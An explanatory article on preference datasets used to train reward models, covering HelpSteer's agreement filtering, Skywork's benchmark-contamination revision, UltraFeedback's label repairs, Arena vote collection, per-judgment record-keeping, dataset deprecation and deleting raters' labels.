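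| Judgments per item | 1 | 3 to 5 | 3 to 5 | 3 to 5 |
| Source of responses | One model | Several models and some people | Same responses | 17 models |
| Published agreement | – | 0.791 (helpfulness) | 0.878 | 0.890 |

The agreement figures are weighted kappas, which penalize large disagreements more than small ones. These high figures cover only the judgments left after filtering. For HelpSteer2, agreement on helpfulness was 0.465 at first. The team then clarified its guidelines on points such as how to score helpfulness when the request itself is unclear, removed unreliable raters, and kept only the three most similar ratings of each response. Agreement rose to 0.706, and then to 0.791 when the team dropped the 10% of samples on which raters were still far apart. In all, the team discarded about half of the annotations. Clearer guidelines may well have helped, but the paper doesn't separate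 their effect from that of the filtering.

Filtering can greatly increase measured agreement by itself. Agreement on the HelpSteer2 comparisons was 0.489 in the raw data, 0.843 after filtering, and 0.878 after NVIDIA also removed ties. If five people chose between two responses by tossing a coin, at least three would always agree, so keeping the three closest answers would produce perfect agreement. NVIDIA's six-point scale weakens this effect without removing it. For example, if five raters answer −3, −2, 1, 2 and 2, where positive numbers favor the second response, the three closest answers average 1.67. The final label is therefore 2, or "better", although two of the five raters preferred the first response.

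*Diverging Preferences* (2024) analyzed the separate annotations of about 12,000 HelpSteer2 pairs and found a kappa of only 0.389 between the preferences implied by raters' scores. Filtering removes the answers a developer needs to see where people disagree.

HelpSteer3's 0.890 seems barely higher than the 0.878 for the earlier comparisons, but the HelpSteer3 figure appears to include ties. If it does, 0.843 is the fairer figure to compare it with.

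HelpSteer3 also shows why detailed records matter. Raters of its general, science and coding pairs mostly gave clear verdicts, while raters of its multilingual pairs gave more ties and near-ties, as HelpSteer2's raters had. Wang and colleagues suggest that HelpSteer3's two vendors trained their raters differently, or that the multilingual prompts were easier because they came from ShareGPT, a collection of early ChatGPT conversations. Neither explanation is enough on its own, because Scale AI supplied both the raters who gave clear verdicts and HelpSteer2's raters, and HelpSteer3's coding prompts also came from ShareGPT. Coding mistakes may be easier to spot, or Scale AI may have changed its training between the two collections. A record of the training materials given to each rater would help settle the question.

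Reward models trained on the newer data did much better on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model scores the better of two responses higher. A Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters scored 66.1% after training on HelpSteer and 88.8% after training on HelpSteer2. But the prompts, responses, raters and number of ratings had all changed, so it isn't clear which change helped. On an optional group of older preference tests, the model trained on HelpSteer was slightly ahead, at 67.7% against 66.5%.

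By May 2025, NVIDIA's team had stopped using RewardBench. The best models were scoring above 95%, and some questions contained clues to the right answer, such as different formatting for right and wrong mathematical answers.

### Why Skywork replaced version 0.1

Skywork's revision is closer to a controlled experiment because it changed little besides the data. In *Skywork-Reward*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) assembled about 80,000 pairs from public datasets, including 7,221 from HelpSteer2, and trained a reward model that ranked first on RewardBench. The benchmark's maintainers then warned them that about 5,000 prompts in the Magpie Ultra part of the data might overlap with RewardBench's prompts. A Llama model had generated the Magpie Ultra prompts, and the maintainers suspected it had seen RewardBench's prompts during training. Version 0.2 of the dataset leaves out the affected pairs.

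Overlap with a test usually inflates scores, so removing it should have lowered them. Instead, the overall scores rose slightly:

| RewardBench category | Smaller model (8B), v0.1 → v0.2 | Larger model (27B), v0.1 → v0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 95.8 → 94.7 | 95.8 → 96.1 |
| Chat Hard | 87.3 → 88.4 | 91.4 → 89.9 |
| Safety | 90.6 → 92.7 | 92.0 → 93.0 |
| Reasoning | 96.2 → 96.7 | 96.1 → 98.1 |
| Overall | 92.5 → 93.1 | 93.8 → 94.3 |

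Liu and colleagues suspect that many of the removed pairs expressed preferences that conflicted with RewardBench's. This is possible because the overlap was in the prompts, and ArmoRM, the reward model that picked the winners in Magpie Ultra, could have rated higher the kind of answer that RewardBench marks as worse. The team left a closer check of the pairs for later. Gains of about half a point could also come from chance differences between training runs. The retraining used a validation set to decide when to stop, which the description of the original training doesn't mention, and this may also have contributed to the gains.

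Version 0.2 still overlaps with RewardBench. The number of matching prompts in the training data fell from 5,402 to 445, but the number of RewardBench prompts with a match fell only from 673 to 460. Removing every remaining match made almost no difference to the scores.

The team also built a more heavily filtered dataset that raised the larger model's score to 96.8. It withheld the resulting models because it couldn't tell whether they were better or had just adapted to the test. That caution was justified. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) found that among top reward models, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to give worse results when used to train a chatbot. On the researchers' own test of picking correct answers, Skywork's larger model averaged 56% and came 14th of 16.

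A later, more thorough revision seems to have made a much bigger difference. In one comparison in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), the version 0.2 model based on Llama 3.1 8B averaged 64.7, while a model of the same size trained on newly curated data averaged 92.8.

### UltraFeedback's repairs

UltraFeedback's labels came from GPT-4, so its revisions illustrate data handling rather than changes in human preferences. *UltraFeedback* (2023) describes a dataset that gives each response scores for separate qualities, a written critique and an overall score. When Argilla, a company that makes data-labeling tools, sorted the responses by overall score, it found that some with a perfect 10 had scathing critiques. Argilla reported the bug and narrowed it down to about 2,000 examples.

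While working on a fix, Argilla ignored the overall scores and averaged the ratings for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following. This changed the preferred response in about half of the pairs. Argilla's version has about 64,000 pairs, so the 2,000 faulty examples can explain only a small part of that change. Most of it came from a different definition of the best response. Anyone who read only "bug fixed" in a changelog would have badly underestimated how much the dataset had changed.

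Even so, the effect on trained models was small. Argilla trained a chatbot, Notus, with the same recipe as an earlier chatbot, Zephyr, changing only the preference data. Notus scored 7.30 on one conversation benchmark, compared with 7.34 for Zephyr. On another, Notus won 91.4% of comparisons, compared with 90.6% for Zephyr.

Argilla had also unknowingly carried over some prompts from TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. In *UltraFeedback contamination with TruthfulQA*, a post on a leaderboard's forum, natolambert warned that Zephyr and a model in development at the Allen Institute for AI had trained on these prompts. A maintainer asked for a list of affected models, then closed the discussion for inactivity. Argilla later published a version without the prompts, followed by one that kept every rejected response instead of one chosen at random. Hugging Face's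 *preference datasets for dpo* lists the contaminated version alongside its replacements.

Reducing several ratings to one winner also hides choices that another developer might make differently. *Helpful or Safe?* rescored 500 UltraFeedback pairs. Two general reward models matched the recorded winner in 73.0% and 74.6% of pairs, but a scorer trained to judge safety matched it in 45.2%. This is expected, because none of UltraFeedback's four ratings measures safety. If a release keeps the separate ratings, a later developer can at least weigh them differently.

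When an AI provides the labels, building a new dataset can be easier than repairing an old one. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) had 30 newer models answer prompts and had an AI judge compare selected pairs of responses. Their method needed as little as one sixth of the annotations to match or beat standard ways of choosing pairs.

### Collecting Arena votes again

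Chatbot Arena can collect human judgments again more easily than most organizations because it has a steady supply of voters. Frick and colleagues published 16,038 of its votes, cast by 6,120 people on responses from 20 models. They point out that they can repeat the collection at any time to cover newer models and changes in preferences. New prompts would also be less likely to have leaked into training data, which was the problem in Skywork's first version.

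A second round would have different voters, prompts and models, however, so a developer couldn't tell which of them had caused a change in the results. Voters' standards may also shift, as they did when Arena's visitors began judging unchanged models more harshly. The published votes average fewer than three per person, too few to measure how consistent individuals are.

The maintainers could include a few hundred old prompts, with their original responses, in the new round. If new voters preferred the same responses as before, the maintainers could attribute changes elsewhere mainly to the new models and prompts. If the new voters preferred different responses, the voters or their standards had probably changed.

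### What to record with each judgment

*AI Competitions and Benchmarks* (2024) recommends documentation such as datasheets, which describe a dataset's purpose, contents, collection, recommended uses and maintenance. Datasheets cover the whole dataset, but a developer deciding whether to reuse a particular label needs details about that label.

| Record | What it helps a developer find out |
|---|---|
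| Date | Whether rules, facts or tastes have changed since |
| Response models and versions | Whether the responses resemble the current model's |
| Guideline version | Which rules the rater applied |
| Interface | Whether the rater could mark a tie, for example |
| Presentation order | Whether raters favor one position |
| Pseudonymous rater | How consistent and influential one person is, and which labels to remove on request |
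| Repeat labels | How firm the preference is |

Some details about a comparison are more useful when recorded together. In HelpSteer2's comparisons, raters preferred the second response in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%. Wang and colleagues suggest that stronger models may have written the second response more often, or that raters favored whatever they read last. If the dataset recorded the presentation order and which model wrote each response, a developer could take pairs from the same two models and compare the results for each order. If a model won more often when its response came second, the order probably mattered.

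The form of the question also affects which preferences are recorded. When HelpSteer2's raters gave two responses the same helpfulness score, they still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. A developer who turned the scores into comparisons would record these cases as ties. Lambert adds that the effect of small interface changes is not well studied, and that people may think a reasoning model is less intelligent if it answers too quickly.

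Recording where the prompts came from is also useful. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) trained models on different parts of UltraFeedback. Average scores ranged from 57.3 to 58.1 when the data was grouped by the strength of the models that wrote the responses, and from 56.7 to 58.9 when it was grouped by prompt source. But the prompt-source groups varied from 811 to about 21,000 examples, and the model trained on the smallest group scored lowest, so group size may explain part of the wider range.

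### An illustrative record

This invented record shows how these details can guide a developer over time.

| Field | Illustrative entry |
|---|---|
| Prompt | "My train was cancelled. How do I get my money back?" |
| Response A, left | Three steps for claiming a refund online (model 3.1) |
| Response B, right | The same steps, with a paragraph on compensation for delays (model 3.0) |
| Label | B is slightly better |
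| Date | May 14, 2025 |
| Guidelines | Version 2, "Prefer the more complete answer" |
| Interface | Side by side, no ties |
| Rater | R-088 |
| Repeat labels | None yet |

In July, the developer trains model 3.2 and keeps the label in the training data at full weight, because the model still writes both kinds of answer and the guidelines and refund procedure haven't changed.

*Reweight.* By September, R-088 has seen the pair twice more as a hidden repeat, and has chosen B once and A once. The developer can train on all three answers by giving B a weight of two thirds and A a weight of one third:

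$$-\tfrac{2}{3}\log\sigma(d)-\tfrac{1}{3}\log\sigma(-d)$$

Here d is B's score minus A's. The loss is lowest when d is ln 2, or about 0.69. With only the original label, the loss would keep falling as the gap grew, even if the preference was weak. The developer should check the presentation order before reweighting. If B was on the right both times it won and on the left when it lost, R-088 may be choosing whichever response is on the right, and the label should get little weight.

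In January 2026, raters start using version 3 of the guidelines, which favors the shortest answer that solves the problem. The current model still writes answers like these, so the pair is useful, but the old label is based on an outdated rule. The developer relabels the pair by asking several raters to judge it again, and adds their judgments with the new date and guideline version. The old label stays in the archive as a correct judgment under version 2.

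In June, the railway starts paying refunds automatically, which makes both answers wrong. A new label would only teach the model to prefer one wrong answer to another. The developer therefore retires the pair by removing it from the next training set, and records why so that people with an earlier version can check whether it affects them.

### Do better records improve models?

The HelpSteer releases changed too many things at once to show what good records contribute. The revisions by Skywork and Argilla isolated the effect of the data better, but they produced small differences, and neither tested record-keeping.

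*When Data is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) provides some of the best evidence for careful selection. The researchers compared five open preference datasets, including UltraFeedback and HelpSteer, by training models on each with the same settings. They then used language models to rate the prompts and a reward model to check the labels, and combined the best examples into a new dataset. It was 30% smaller than the best of the five, but models trained on it scored higher on key benchmarks.

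In four of the five datasets, the reward model's preferences matched only 70 to 80% of the labels. The model may not have been independent, because the research group that built it has published a training collection that includes UltraFeedback and HelpSteer. The study selected examples by apparent quality, not by age, guideline version or rater.

A direct test would use one dataset with complete records. Researchers would train one chatbot on all the judgments and another on what remained after removing those the records showed to be outdated. They would train a third after removing the same number at random, to check that any improvement didn't come from using less data. People would then compare the chatbots without knowing which was which. Frick and colleagues did something similar for reward models by training chatbots with different ones and putting them on Arena for visitors to judge.

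### Withdrawing a dataset

Some datasets have problems that a new version can't fix, or that their maintainers won't fix. *Deprecating Benchmarks* (2025) proposes a process for retiring benchmarks that would also suit preference datasets. Someone assesses the problem, writes a report for users, and notifies them. The outcome can range from a partial update to complete withdrawal. Citing Luccioni and colleagues (2022), the paper notes that some abandoned benchmarks have no developers left to issue a notice. It therefore suggests that public agencies, industry groups or public-interest groups could publish lists of deprecated benchmarks, and that they should be especially transparent because their motives may differ.

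Notices alone don't stop people from using old data. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (2024) reports that deprecated datasets often remain in use, even in peer-reviewed papers. It recommends that repositories give every changed file a new version number, name a contact person and keep a permanent page explaining each withdrawal.

Copies make datasets harder to correct or withdraw. YodelJudo used a model trained on another copy of UltraFeedback and, after learning about the TruthfulQA prompts, had to ask the model's developers in *TruthfulQA contamination* whether they had filtered those prompts out. Skywork's collection also contains pairs from HelpSteer2. If NVIDIA corrected or withdrew those pairs, Skywork's copy would stay the same until someone updated it. A dataset assembled from others should therefore keep each pair's original identifier and version number.

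### Deleting someone's ratings

A person may also want to withdraw their own ratings. Their right to do this depends partly on the terms they accepted, which can differ between paid raters, visitors to a public website and users who press a thumbs-up button. The terms should say how long the company keeps ratings and whether it stores a separate copy of the rated conversation, because deleting a chat from an account may not delete that copy. They should also say whether deletion extends to datasets the company has already shared and models it has already trained. To find a person's ratings, the company needs a record linking that person to a pseudonym, and it should store this record separately from the dataset.

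Deleting a label doesn't change a model that has already trained on it. Suppose 73 of 100 judgments prefer response A to response B, so a reward model learns to score A about 0.99 higher. If a rater withdraws one of those 73 judgments and the developer retrains the reward model, the gap falls only to 0.98. But if one rater supplied 40 of the 73 and withdraws them all, 33 judgments for A and 27 for B remain, and the gap falls to 0.20 after retraining. A chatbot trained with the old reward model would then need retraining too.

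The influence can also reach other companies' models. Wang and colleagues list ArmoRM among the reward models trained with GPT-4-generated data, and ArmoRM was used to choose the preferred responses in the Magpie part of Skywork's dataset. Deleting the GPT-4-generated data today would not remove those choices from Skywork's dataset or undo their effect on the models trained on it.
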